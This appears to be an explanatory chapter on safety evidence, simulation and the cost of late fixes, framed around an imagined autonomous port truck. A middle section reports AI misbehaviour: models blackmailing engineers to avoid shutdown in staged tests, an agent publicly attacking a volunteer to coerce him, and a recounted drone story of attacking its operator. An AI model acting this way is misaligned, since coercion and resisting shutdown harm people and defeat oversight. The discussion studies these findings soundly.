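Extra runs helped a little because they reduced the random error in the simulated estimate. They can't remove an error built into the simulator, so the team had to improve the simulator.

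After the pass, the imaginary team runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and gets a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. That narrow interval applies only to the simulator, not the real vehicle. The 500 real runs on their own are consistent with a rate from about 1.8% to 5%. Zhao and colleagues say that a team needs separate evidence, such as evidence about the quality of the simulator's physics, before it applies simulated results to the real vehicle.

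Passing is weak evidence, especially when failures are rare. If 500 real runs and 2,000 simulated runs all went well, the two estimates would agree, yet by the rule of three the real failure rate could be as high as 0.6%. The rates can also match when the failures differ, for example if the simulated truck has trouble only with cranes and the real one only with crouching workers. Failing is more informative, because either the simulator is inaccurate or the real sample was unusual. Zhao and colleagues add that their measure treats errors in both directions alike, although a simulator that misses a real hazard does far more damage than one that shows a hazard that doesn't exist.

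The port company could try something similar with its one sighting by putting a crouching figure into the simulated yard and replaying the third day. If the simulated truck detects the figure every time, something in the simulator is wrong, perhaps the camera images or the lighting, and the same error may have caused other clean results.

### Sightings that mislead

A live test can appear to show a hazard that isn't real for several reasons. One is that the test differed from normal operation. For example, the prototype's camera may have been on a temporary bracket that blocked part of the view, and the production truck won't have that bracket. The golf cart that mistook a printed car for a bed had this kind of problem.

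Someone may also have staged the event. If the test team had put a dummy between the trailers, the recording would show that the truck fails to detect a crouching dummy, but not that port workers crouch there. An hour of watching the yard might settle whether they do.

The team may also misread what happened. If the camera log's clock ran two seconds behind the brake log's, the AI model may have detected the worker in time, and the truck may have been about to stop when the supervisor stepped in.

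All of these are worth checking, but they are also convenient excuses for a team that wants to keep its design. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists confirmation bias among the main weaknesses of current safety cases. Engineers presume that the system is safe, look for support and tend to ignore evidence against it. He thinks the bias is more likely if they write the safety case after the design is complete, because they are then under pressure to show that the system is safe. Under his method, they stop after writing each level of the argument and look for ways its claims could be false. The port team could do the same with its excuses. If the engineers blame the bracket, they should have to show that the truck detects a crouching worker once the bracket is gone.

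Seeing a hazard can also persuade people more than it should. A video of a trailer rolling towards a worker will probably persuade people in a meeting more than a log entry of the same event, but the video is better evidence only if it resolves something the log leaves uncertain. It may help to have the engineers write down their probability estimates from the log before anyone plays the video.

Even an event that never happened can persuade people. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated test of an AI-enabled drone. According to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023), he said the drone's task was to destroy missile sites, with a human operator giving final approval. In his account, training had rewarded the drone for destroying the sites, so it attacked the operator who was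 holding it back. After further training not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to control it.

The story spread widely on social media after the Royal Aeronautical Society, which organised the event, published a summary. The Air Force then denied that it had run any such simulation. Hamilton said that he "misspoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) notes that outsiders cannot verify every simulation the Air Force may have run, but finds no evidence that the incident occurred as he first described it.

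Hamilton also said that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to realise that the outcome was plausible. That is a reasonable defence of the thought experiment as paper analysis, and a team designing such a drone should consider the scenario. But someone can invent a story like this whether or not any real drone would behave that way, so it should change a Bayesian estimate of the hazard very little. Many readers treated it as a test result. Even in Hamilton's first account, the test was a simulation, which would have been weaker evidence than a live test. Asking for the date, the software version and the log would have quickly revealed that no test had been run.

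### Blackmail in an invented company

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which AI models from several developers worked as agents in invented company scenarios. Some models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that the company's own model, Claude Opus 4, did so in up to 96% of runs.

Tests like these are part of wider research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers or users would oppose. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares this research with studies in the 1960s and 1970s that claimed to find language in apes. It objects that many claims about scheming depend on anecdotes, that studies often lack hypotheses and control conditions, and that the subject invites motivated reasoning. It accepts that some of the research is well done, and it doesn't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely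 in future AI models. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) adds that the experiments poorly match real-world conditions, and asks researchers to separate what a system can do from what it tends to do. It looks for real incidents in public sources.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), who run such tests, concede much of this in their follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They describe their scenarios as early warning signs, not real incidents. They searched for failures on purpose, often tailoring a scenario to a particular AI model, and they accept that a simulated workplace never perfectly matches a real one. An AI model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. They ran each scenario 20 times per AI model, which they consider enough to show that a behaviour recurs but too few to rank the AI models. Even an AI model with no failures in 20 runs could have a true failure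 rate of about 14% in that scenario.

The dispute involves two claims. The first is that this AI model will produce blackmail when it receives inputs of this kind. The test shows this directly, even though the company is invented, because it uses the real model. The second is that the same thing will happen in ordinary offices. For that claim the test is a simulation, because the emails, the engineers and the threat of a shutdown are all made up.

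A deliberate search weakens the second claim further. If a researcher tries 50 scenarios, and each has a 5% chance of producing blackmail for some reason peculiar to that scenario, the researcher has a 92% chance of seeing blackmail at least once. The number of scenarios that produced nothing therefore matters as much as the one that produced blackmail.

Later experiments at Anthropic partly support both sides. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues conclude that the AI model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on how AI systems behave in the fiction it learned from. In a related test about sabotage, it misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The test changed the name but kept the scenario the same, which is the sort of control critics had found missing, and the result supports the suspicion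 that theatrical scenarios make the behaviour more common. But Kutasov and colleagues also trace the problem to a gap in training. Most of the safety training at the time was ordinary chat, with no examples of the model using tools to act by itself, and customers who gave it tools were relying on that same training.

Real events have also begun to resemble the staged ones. Lynch and colleagues describe a case in which a volunteer rejected an autonomous agent's contribution to a software library, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision. One incident isn't enough to estimate a rate, but it makes it harder to argue that agents try to coerce people only in fictional companies.

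### What people changed after staged tests and real incidents

Anthropic changed its training after the staged results. Kutasov and colleagues first trained the AI model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in scenarios much like the test, which lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's explanation of its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on scenarios similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on measures that the training had not covered. Kutasov and colleagues call such fixes risky because they make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.

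A different set of examples worked better, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI model gives advice. This set was about 28 times smaller and much less like the test, yet it improved the test score just as much, and the model also did better on a broader assessment.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original evaluation. The score is weak evidence in Haiku 4.5's case, because Anthropic had trained that model and one other released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The port company could make the same mistake by training its truck on thousands of pictures of the test dummy.

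Real accidents have led to broader changes. Hawkins traces the safety case, now used in many industries, to disasters including the 1957 Windscale reactor fire, the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform.

These cases differ in too many ways to show that people respond to real events and ignore staged ones. The disasters killed people or damaged property, led to official investigations and concerned whole industries. Anthropic was retraining its own product, which is cheaper than rebuilding an oil platform, and the blackmail was only one of several problems found in its assessment of the Claude 4 models. In 2026, agents in AI laboratories' own tests reached real outside systems, and those incidents also differ from the blackmail scenarios in who was affected and who was watching. To isolate the effect of the setting, a researcher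 would have to compare hazards of similar severity and repair cost, some of which the developers had seen in a live test and others only in a model.

An accident may expose a hazard that could have been found without one. Hawkins describes the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's report on the accident found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and that preparing the safety case with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss.

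## Estimating what a late fix will cost

Suppose the port company decides to fit a low-mounted sensor to its trucks to address the crouching hazard. Its managers will want to know what the change costs and how much cheaper it would have been a year earlier. Engineers usually express the difference as a cost multiplier, which is the cost of fixing a flaw in a given phase divided by the cost of fixing it in the phase where it arose. Published multipliers for late fixes range from about 1 to more than 1,500, so a team that copies one from a textbook could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

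### The parts of the cost

The table shows what the new sensor might cost if the company discovers the hazard in each of three phases. The figures are invented and in thousands of dollars. They are based on one prototype during testing and 12 trucks in operation.

| Part of the cost | Found in requirements | Found in testing | Found in operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redesign | 20 | 30 | 30 |
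| Rework of everything built on the flaw | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| Repeated tests and approvals | 0 | 40 | 90 |
| Delay | 0 | 40 | 180 |
| Changes to existing trucks | 0 | 10 | 120 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 500 |
| Multiplier | 1 | 9 | 25 |

Redesign work grows the least with delay, because engineers have to choose a sensor and find a place for it no matter when they learn of the hazard. The work gets somewhat harder later because the sensor has to fit around existing parts, and the people who made the original choices may have left.

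Rework grows as people build on a flaw, not simply as time passes. *An Ounce of Prevention* (McConnell, 2001) describes a software team that, in a hurry to ship, adds printing to the code that draws the screen. Three months later the product still hasn't shipped, users want better printing, and the two functions have become so entangled that separating them is slow and error-prone. McConnell adds that changing one sentence in a requirements document can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of test cases and many pages of the user manual. If the team had done no work on the program during those three months, separating the two functions would have been about as easy as before.

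The cost of repeating tests and approvals rises in steps, because each test the truck passes is one the company may have to repeat if it changes the design. A new sensor probably wouldn't affect the braking distance results, but the team would have to retest how well the truck detects people. The largest step may come when an independent assessor accepts the safety case, because the assessor would have to review it again after a later change.

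The cost of a delay depends on what it holds up. A delay during requirements holds up a few engineers who have other work to do, while one in operation leaves 12 trucks idle for three weeks, at an assumed $5,000 per truck per week. Teams can easily underestimate such indirect costs. *Design Error Costs in Construction Projects* used a questionnaire to collect estimates for 139 projects. Direct costs of design errors averaged 6.85% of the contract value and indirect costs 7.36%. By these estimates, a budget that included only direct costs would have missed about half the total. The figures are practitioners' perceptions, not audited accounts, and they don't compare early errors with late ones.

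The cost of changing existing trucks rises with every truck delivered. With 100 trucks in operation instead of 12, the last two parts of the table would come to $2.5 million and the multiplier would be 135. If the company could fix the problem with software sent by radio, with no time out of service and the other costs unchanged, those two parts would disappear and the multiplier would be 10. The multiplier for the same hazard found in the same phase can therefore be 10, 25 or 135.

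These totals exclude the cost of any accident that happens before the repair. Some published figures don't separate repair costs from accident losses. McConnell, for example, illustrates the cost of late defects with two American space missions that failed in 1999, when software errors cost hundreds of millions of dollars. That figure measures the loss of the missions, because nobody could repair the errors.

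### NASA's multipliers

The best-known figures for large machines come from a study led by NASA's Johnson Space Center. *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004) estimates how the cost of fixing an error in the requirements depends on when the team finds it.

| Phase in which the team finds the error | Cost relative to fixing it during requirements |
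| --- | --- |
| Requirements | 1 |
| Design | 3 to 8 |
| Build | 7 to 16 |
| Integration and test | 21 to 78 |
| Operation | 29 to more than 1,500 |

The estimates come from three methods: building up costs from the bottom, breaking down total costs, and working from the top down on a hypothetical project. The results assume a system of hardware and software comparable to a large spacecraft, a military aircraft or a small communications satellite.

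The estimates agree fairly well for the early phases, where the highest is less than three times the lowest. For operation, the highest is more than 50 times the lowest, which is too wide a range to budget with. One likely reason is that operation covers very different situations, such as fixing an aircraft in a hangar and fixing a satellite in orbit, where no mechanic can reach it.

The multipliers apply only to errors in the requirements. If a technician fits a bracket badly during the build, nobody could have fixed it in an earlier phase, so its multiplier starts from 1 in the build phase. The total also depends on how long the fix would take at a multiplier of 1. If correcting a requirement takes half a day, a multiplier of 78 means 39 days of work, which a large project can absorb. A multiplier of 3 on a six-month redesign means 18 months.

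### Where the steep curve came from

The belief in steep multipliers goes back to Barry Boehm, an American software engineer who first reported the effect in 1976. His 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* combined data on large systems from IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs into a curve that writers have copied ever since. For large projects, the curve rises about a hundredfold before the software is delivered. Boehm also had data suggesting a much flatter curve for small projects, which people quote less often. According to McConnell, Boehm and Philip Papaccio reported in 1988 that requirements errors that reached users could cost 50 to 200 times as much to correct as errors fixed near their origin.

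In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) use the term "delayed issue effect" for the belief that a flaw takes far more effort to fix the longer it stays in a project. They surveyed software practitioners about 11 supposed laws of their field, and the one that got the most agreement was that requirements errors are cheapest to fix early and most expensive to fix in production. Only 16 practitioners rated it, but the result is consistent with how often the claim appears in textbooks.

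The evidence behind it was thin. Menzies and colleagues traced the citations and found that nearly all led to Boehm's book or related work. The original studies didn't publish individual data points, and "cost" meant effort in some places and calendar time or price in others. They found nine sources with real project data, including Boehm's original four and the NASA study itself.

They also examined a table in the NASA paper that lists nine earlier estimates as studies of error costs. Only one of the nine, Boehm's book, uses real project data. Four are fictitious examples. Another gives no source for its suspiciously neat multipliers of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The other three are a pen-and-paper exercise, an extrapolation from the defect counts of a single project, and a work missing from the bibliography. This doesn't refute NASA's own multipliers, which came from the three methods described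 above, but the nine estimates amount to only one piece of evidence, even though they all point the same way.

Some older data also show late fixes taking little longer than early ones. Menzies and colleagues cite figures from the Johnson Space Center for certain non-critical defects, which took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. At the other extreme, workshop participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that defects in large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much, respectively, to fix after delivery, but they didn't provide the underlying data.

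Both sides cite a 1998 report on Hughes Aircraft. McConnell uses it to argue that the old rule still holds, because the average requirements defect took ten times as much effort to correct in system testing as in requirements analysis. The report's tables cover more than 66,000 defects, and Menzies and colleagues see signs in them that the rise need not be exponential and that effort can even fall from one phase to the next. Both readings can be correct, since effort can rise tenfold over a whole project and still fall between some phases.

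### The test on 171 software projects

Menzies and colleagues then tested the effect on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. All used the Team Software Process, a method from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Developers who follow it log their working time to the minute. For every defect that escapes the phase in which it was introduced, they record that phase and the phase in which it was removed.

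To get the repair time for a defect, the researchers took all the time spent on a task that removed defects, such as a review or a test, and divided it by the number of defects it removed. If three people spend 30 minutes each on a review and remove nine defects, each defect has a repair time of 10 minutes. The figure therefore includes the time needed to find the defect and check the repair. These are the medians, in minutes:

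| Where the team removed the defect | Requirements errors | Design errors | Coding errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First review | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Unit test | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Integration test | 33 | 17 | 14 |
| System test | 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Acceptance test | Too few to report | 14 | 16 |

These data show nothing close to a hundredfold rise, even among the slow repairs. At the 90th percentile, requirements errors took 42 minutes in the first review and 126 minutes in system testing, or three times as long. Only one group, errors made during planning, stood out in the statistical tests. These took a median of 24 minutes if the team found them in unit testing, compared with 8 minutes in a requirements review. Menzies and colleagues conclude that the data contain no evidence for the delayed issue effect.

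Their definition of the effect is strict, though, because the effort in a late phase has to exceed the sum of the efforts in all the earlier phases. A smaller rise may well be present, since every median in the table for integration, system and acceptance testing is between 18% and 154% higher than the median for the first review. But the measure could produce such a rise by itself, because slow test runs count as repair time.

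It is less clear how far the result applies to a company that builds trucks, because the projects were mostly small. The paper gives their median length as 46 days in one place and 61 in another. The median team had six or seven people, and the median product had about 4,200 lines of code. In a two-month project, there isn't time to build much that depends on a flaw. Boehm's data showed a flatter curve for small projects, so the two sets of results may not conflict.

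The Team Software Process may also have reduced how much the cost of a fix rises with delay. Developers using it check their own work against a personal list of past mistakes before colleagues inspect it, and 44% of the defects in the data had been removed before coding began. Two of the paper's authors disclose that they worked for the institute that created the method. They doubt that it changes projects enough to remove such a large effect, but they accept that the teams who choose it may be unusual.

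The data also end at delivery, so they don't cover units in use. Menzies and colleagues reply that the classic studies reported steep rises well before delivery, which should have appeared in these data too. That is a good argument against the early part of Boehm's curve as a general law, but it doesn't apply to the cost of recalling 12 trucks. The study also measured only working time, which leaves out idle machines, fees and new parts.

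Medians also don't show how much total effort to budget for. Suppose a project makes 100 late repairs, of which 99 take one day and one takes 200 days. The median and 90th percentile are both one day, but the average is about three days, and about two thirds of the total effort went into a single repair. Menzies and colleagues point out that long repairs would appear in the upper percentiles if they were common. Rare ones would not, and the repair of a serious hazard that nobody noticed until a live test is quite likely to be one of these. Averaging within a task hides even more. If a review finds nine spelling mistakes and one wrong requirement, all ten get the same repair time.

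The sample included aviation and medical-device projects, but the researchers couldn't analyse subgroups reliably because each was too small and the times varied too much. They suggest that the effect may still occur in high-assurance software and complex architectures. They give the example of an aircraft carrier, where a bad early decision about the ship's basic design may be too expensive to reverse, while the software for its lifts or radar displays stays easy to change.

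### Two drone programmes

An aerospace company's records of two drone programmes are a closer match for the port truck, because they cover hardware, flight tests and service. Over seven years, with an average of about 20 people working, the company set 211 system-level requirements and logged 58 cases in which the design failed to meet one.

| Stage | Cases that began here | Cases the company found here |
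| --- | --- | --- |
| Before it fixed the concept | 32 | 8 |
| Between fixing the concept and freezing the design | 25 | 7 |
| After the design freeze, including testing | 1 | 19 |
| In service | 0 | 24 |

Of the 58 mistakes, 57 were in place before the design freeze, but the company found 43 after it, including 13 in the final flight tests. Early decisions were also the least reliable, since 59% of the activities in the concept stage led to a missed requirement.

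Mistakes from the concept stage needed 2.9 times as much rework if the company found them during design, 15.1 times as much if it found them in testing, and 13.0 times as much in service. The in-service figure is lower than the testing figure because the company often relaxed the requirement, changed how customers operated the drone and accepted the shortfall instead of repairing drones already in service. That lowers the cost of the fix but leaves the customer with a less capable aircraft, and it may not be acceptable at all if the mistake creates a hazard.

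These multipliers count the activities engineers must repeat, not hours or dollars. The activities come from the company's own development procedure, which lists everything to redo between the original mistake and its discovery, so a later discovery almost automatically means a longer list. A team that took sensible shortcuts would have done less work than the procedure requires.

Their advantage is that they compare the amount of rework each mistake actually required with the amount the same mistake would have required if someone had noticed it immediately. Most of the software data compare defects found early with different defects found late. If difficult defects are harder to notice as well as harder to repair, the late ones will take longer to fix even if waiting adds nothing. The data could also understate the effect of waiting, because a team near its deadline may postpone its hardest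 repairs to the next version, where they drop out of the data.

### Later software data

*The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021) describes a public collection of records on software projects carried out between 2010 and 2017. The dataset is named after a research project, Composing Effective Software Assurance Workflows. It covers 61,817 tasks in 45 projects, five of them safety-critical, and includes a file of more than 35,000 defects.

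Jones, in *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, plotted repair times for about 7,000 defects from one of the safety-critical projects. He fitted a curve in which repair time grows with the square root of the number of phases between making the mistake and finding it:

$$t \approx k\sqrt{d}$$

Here $t$ is the repair time, $d$ the number of phases and $k$ a constant. A defect found four phases after its origin takes twice as long to repair as one found after a single phase, and one found after nine phases takes three times as long. Jones had to decide which phases to merge, and he treated all neighbouring phases as equally far apart. He thinks a better model might change the shape of the curve but probably not its upward direction.

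NASA's figures rise much more steeply than Jones's. In NASA's five phases, design comes one phase after requirements and integration comes three phases after. On Jones's curve, a requirements error found in integration takes about 1.7 times as long to repair as one found in design, while NASA's multipliers make it seven to ten times as expensive. The two measure different things, since Jones counts developers' minutes on one software project and NASA was estimating the full cost of work on spacecraft and aircraft.

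Jones's result agrees better with the table of medians from the 171 projects. He found a modest rise where Menzies and colleagues found no effect, mostly because he fitted a trend and they looked for a dramatic rise. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both sets of records came from the same repository and from teams that used the Team Software Process.

*What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,128 bugs found after release in open-source projects with the same number found before release in the same projects. The median time from opening a report to closing it was 14 days for bugs found before release. For bugs found after release, it was 25 days in C and C++ programs and 28 days in Java programs. The number of people involved hardly changed, with a median of two before release and two or three after.

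So the time roughly doubled, but these are calendar days, including days when nobody was working on the bug. A program sorted the bugs into the two groups, partly by the wording of the reports, though a manual check of 400 reports found only 12 mistakes. The bigger problem is that the groups contain different kinds of bug. Those found after release were in much older code, especially in C and C++, and Cotroneo and colleagues think they are difficult because developers have to reconstruct the context that the code depends on. Such bugs might have been slow to fix before release too.

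### When the curve is steep and when it is flat

These results are easier to reconcile if each part of the cost changes differently with delay. The software studies measure redesign and some of the rework and testing. NASA's figures are for systems with hardware, long approval processes and units that may be impossible to reach. The conditions in the next table come partly from inference from the studies and partly from adding up the parts of the cost.

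| Condition | Steeper curve | Flatter curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What has to change | Wiring, moulds, structural parts | Software that the team can update remotely |
| Who has to approve it | An outside assessor or regulator | The team itself, after its own tests |
| What depends on the flaw | Many other parts and documents | One part with a stable connection to the rest |
| Units in use | Many, or hard to reach | None, or one prototype |
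| Length of the project | Years | Weeks |
| Type of flaw | A wrong requirement or basic design choice | A local coding mistake |

The cost of fixes doesn't always rise steeply over a large safety-critical project. Menzies and colleagues describe a missile-defence system with about a million lines of code, in which design changes took only about twice the effort of changes to the code and tests. The cost of fixes rose slowly over the project, which Boehm attributed to a process that dealt with the riskiest architectural questions first. If a team starts by settling the decisions that the most other decisions depend on, the flaws it finds later tend to be local.

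*Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation* (2026) lists three requirements for early checking to save money: errors must be able to spread from one stage to the next, later discovery must mean more rework, and people must have some way of detecting the errors early. The third is the hardest to meet in the case of the crouching worker. If nobody on the design team could have learned how port workers connect brake hoses, the $20,000 repair was never an option, and the multiplier of 25 compares an actual cost with a hypothetical one. But in this case the company could have sent someone to watch the yard for a day.

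Early detection also costs money, and Jones points out that claims about the savings from finding mistakes early usually leave this cost out. He gives the example of people who won't read a requirements document but will happily try out running software. A fair comparison would add the cost of the early search, including searches that find nothing, to the cost of the early repair.

### Where an AI model falls

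Like an ordinary software problem, a flaw in an AI model can be fixed without rebuilding hardware, but how flat its cost curve is depends on the repair. The port company could add a rule outside the model, such as requiring the driver of a coupled trailer to press a button before the truck moves. It could train the existing model further on pictures of crouching people. Or it could train a new model from scratch, which is normally much more expensive.

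Repeated testing is likely to be the largest part of the cost for the second and third options. When a programmer changes one function in an ordinary program, the team can often work out which other functions use it. But further training may adjust millions of numbers throughout the AI model, so a truck that learns to detect crouching workers could get worse at detecting cyclists. The company therefore has to repeat most of its detection tests, including those that seem unrelated to crouching. An outside body that has approved the truck may also want to see the new results.

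Distributing a fix can be almost free or impossible. A developer that runs an AI model on its own computers can replace it for every user at once. A developer that has published its model for anyone to download can release a corrected version but can't make people stop using the old one.

Research on the timing of safety training gives only indirect evidence about the cost of a late fix. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, in which it learns from a huge collection of text. They used the same data and safety measures each time, including removing and rewriting harmful material, but started the measures either at the beginning or after 20% or 60% of the text. When the finished models generated text in the standard way, starting at 20% or 60% often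 gave the most robust behaviour, and the advantage was clearest after further training on harmless material. When the generation method was designed to favour safe output, starting at the beginning made the models easier to steer.

All of these start times fall before release, and Sam and colleagues were comparing how well the measures worked. Their result is still a reason not to assume that the earliest possible intervention is always best for an AI model. Anthropic's retraining against blackmail, described in the previous section, suggests that the choice of examples can also matter a great deal. Neither study compares the cost of repairing the same flaw early and late, so neither provides a multiplier.

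The same gap exists for errors in training data. *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines* takes its cost figures from software and manufacturing, and acknowledges that researchers still need to test whether the principle that late fixes cost more carries over to labelling, by running identical checks at different stages. A steep curve does seem plausible. If someone labelling pictures for the truck's AI model marks a crouching worker as cargo, correcting the label before training takes seconds, but correcting it afterwards also requires another round of training and testing.

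### Estimating the cost for one hazard

A team can usually get a better estimate by pricing the five parts for its own hazard than by using a published multiplier. For the truck, the engineers would list the drawings, parts, programs and documents that depend on the current sensor layout, the test results that the new sensor would invalidate, the approvals that would need renewing, and the trucks that a mechanic would have to visit. They would put a low and a high price on each item, then check the total against published multipliers. If the team estimates that a hardware change after integration would cost only 1.5 times as much as an early fix, it has probably left something out.

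The company's own history is a better guide than NASA's if it is in a usable form. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (Goruslu, 2026) studied a large software company that had years of records on defects and how its developers fixed them, but had used them almost entirely to close individual cases. To calculate its own multipliers, the port company would need to record, for each change, the phase in which the flaw arose, the phase in which someone found it, the total cost including repeated tests, and an estimate of what the same fix would have cost at the start. It should keep the average and the most expensive cases as well as the median, for the reason given above.

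Once the hazard is known, the multiplier is of little use, because nobody can return to the requirements phase and pay $20,000. The company can still influence how much the cost will rise before the next milestone. With the invented figures, the repair costs $180,000 while there is one prototype and $500,000 once 12 trucks are in operation, so waiting until then would add $320,000, even if no one is hurt in the meantime.

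## Choosing when to test live

The port company could finish its truck before testing it in the real yard, or it could test a rough prototype there a year earlier. In an early test, the team may find flaws while few other parts depend on the flawed ones. But a prototype is less like the finished truck, so the team will miss some of the finished truck's flaws and find others that the finished truck won't have. The prototype is also more likely to hurt someone, because the team has had less time to find and fix its faults.

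### The rule

It makes sense to test earlier if the expected saving in repairs exceeds the cost of the extra test plus the added expected cost of accidents:

$$n \times c \times (m_{\text{late}} - m_{\text{early}}) > T + \Delta p \times L$$

Here $n$ is the number of flaws the team expects to find in the early test and would otherwise find later, and $c$ is the cost of fixing one of them in the phase where it arose. The two values of $m$ are the cost multipliers for the later and earlier phases. $T$ is the cost of the extra test, $\Delta p$ is the added chance of an accident, and $L$ is what the accident would cost.

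$T$ is easy to underestimate. It includes preparing the prototype, closing part of the yard and paying the staff, but also tracing faults that only the prototype has. If five such faults cost $30,000 each to trace, they add $150,000 to $T$.

The added chance of a serious accident, $\Delta p$, should cover the whole project, not just the early test. Suppose the early test has a 1.5% chance of causing a serious accident, but the repairs that follow it reduce the final test's chance of causing one from 2% to 1.5%. The early test then adds about one percentage point. If it also reveals a hazard that would otherwise have reached customers, $\Delta p$ could be negative, meaning the early test makes the project safer overall.

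### Three plans for the port truck

Suppose the truck's requirements contain ten flaws, each of which would cost $20,000, or one unit, to fix immediately. These figures and the plans below are invented. The multipliers are the low ends of NASA's ranges, which are estimates of uncertain reliability, as explained in the previous section.

- Plan A: the team finds six flaws by simulation during design and three in a final live test. One escapes into operation.
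- Plan B: the team skips simulation and finds eight flaws in the final live test. Two escape.
- Plan C: the team follows plan A but also tests a prototype live during the build, where it finds two flaws. It finds one more in the final test, and one escapes.

| Phase in which someone finds the flaw | Multiplier | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | 3 | 6 flaws | 0 | 6 flaws |
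| Build | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 flaws |
| Integration and test | 21 | 3 flaws | 8 flaws | 1 flaw |
| Operation | 29 | 1 flaw | 2 flaws | 1 flaw |
| Total in units | | 110 | 226 | 82 |
| Total in dollars | | 2,200,000 | 4,520,000 | 1,640,000 |

Plan C saves $560,000 over plan A, all of it from finding two flaws when the cost multiplier is 7 instead of 21. If the prototype test adds a 1% chance of a $20 million accident, the expected cost is $200,000. That leaves $360,000 to pay for the test.

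Each flaw found in the prototype test instead of the final test saves $280,000. If the team found only one, the company would have $80,000 left to pay for the test. If it found none, the company would have taken the risk and paid for the test without saving anything on repairs. But if the team also found the flaw missed under plan A, it would save another $440,000 in repairs and remove a possible hazard from daily operation.

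In this example, simulation saves much more than the early live test. Plan A costs $2.32 million less than plan B, about four times the further saving from plan C. A company that can afford only one should therefore start with the simulation, unless it has reason to think that no model would show its worst flaws.

The company could also test a more complete truck halfway between the build and the final test. If the multiplier at that point is 14, finding a flaw there rather than in the final test saves 7 units, compared with 14 for an earlier test. The later prototype would have to reveal about twice as many of these flaws to save as much, or be enough safer to make up the difference.

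### When the curve is flat

If a fix costs the same in every phase, repairs cost $200,000 under each plan. Plan C then saves nothing over plan A, and the company must still pay for the prototype test and accept the added risk.

Jones's square-root curve, fitted to repair times from a software project, lies between these extremes. If a fix costs $20,000 one phase after the mistake, it costs about $28,000 in the build and $35,000 in the final test. Plan C would save about $13,000, which might not pay for closing the yard for a day.

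The next table assumes that the prototype test costs $150,000 and that an accident would cost $20 million.

| Multipliers for build and final test | Saving from plan C | Added chance of an accident at which the saving is used up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 and 78, the high ends of NASA's ranges | $2,480,000 | 11.7% |
| 7 and 21, the low ends | $560,000 | 2.1% |
| 1.4 and 1.7, from Jones's curve | About $13,000 | The saving doesn't cover the test |
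| 1 and 1 | $0 | The saving doesn't cover the test |

As the first row shows, a company that followed the rule literally could accept almost a 12% chance of a serious accident to save on repairs, and the port workers in danger would get none of the savings. So the company should first set a limit on the risk it will impose on anyone, and use the rule only to choose between plans within that limit.

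The team can't measure the 1% directly either. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 test programmes without an accident to show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1% per programme. It has to estimate the figure from what could go wrong and how well the precautions would work. It can then check whether the decision would change if the true figure were three times as high. In this example it would, because a 3% chance of the accident has an expected cost of $600,000, which is more than the saving in repairs.

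### Weapon programmes that found problems late

The US Government Accountability Office, or GAO, audits government programmes for Congress. GAO's *A More Constructive Test Approach Is Key to Better Weapon System Outcomes* (2000) compared testing in four weapon programmes with testing at five large companies, including Boeing and Intel. It adopted one company's term, "late-cycle churn", for the scramble to fix a serious problem that someone discovers late in development. These are three of the four programmes, along with a cargo trailer that GAO also describes:

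| Programme | What the tests showed | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DarkStar, a reconnaissance drone | It crashed on its second flight | The cost doubled to $212 million, and the Pentagon cancelled the programme before learning whether the drone was useful |
| THAAD, a missile that intercepts other missiles | Eight flight tests in a row failed | The first version took over eight years instead of just under five, and cost $4.2 billion instead of $2.5 billion |
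| SLAM-ER, a missile launched from aircraft | Only 5 of 11 firings succeeded when its future users tested it | The Navy redesigned it and ordered a second round of user tests |
| An Army cargo trailer | It damaged the trucks that towed it | The Army had already agreed to buy about 6,700, and put most of them into storage |

The trailer is the simplest case for testing earlier, because the Army signed a five-year production contract before it had tested the design.

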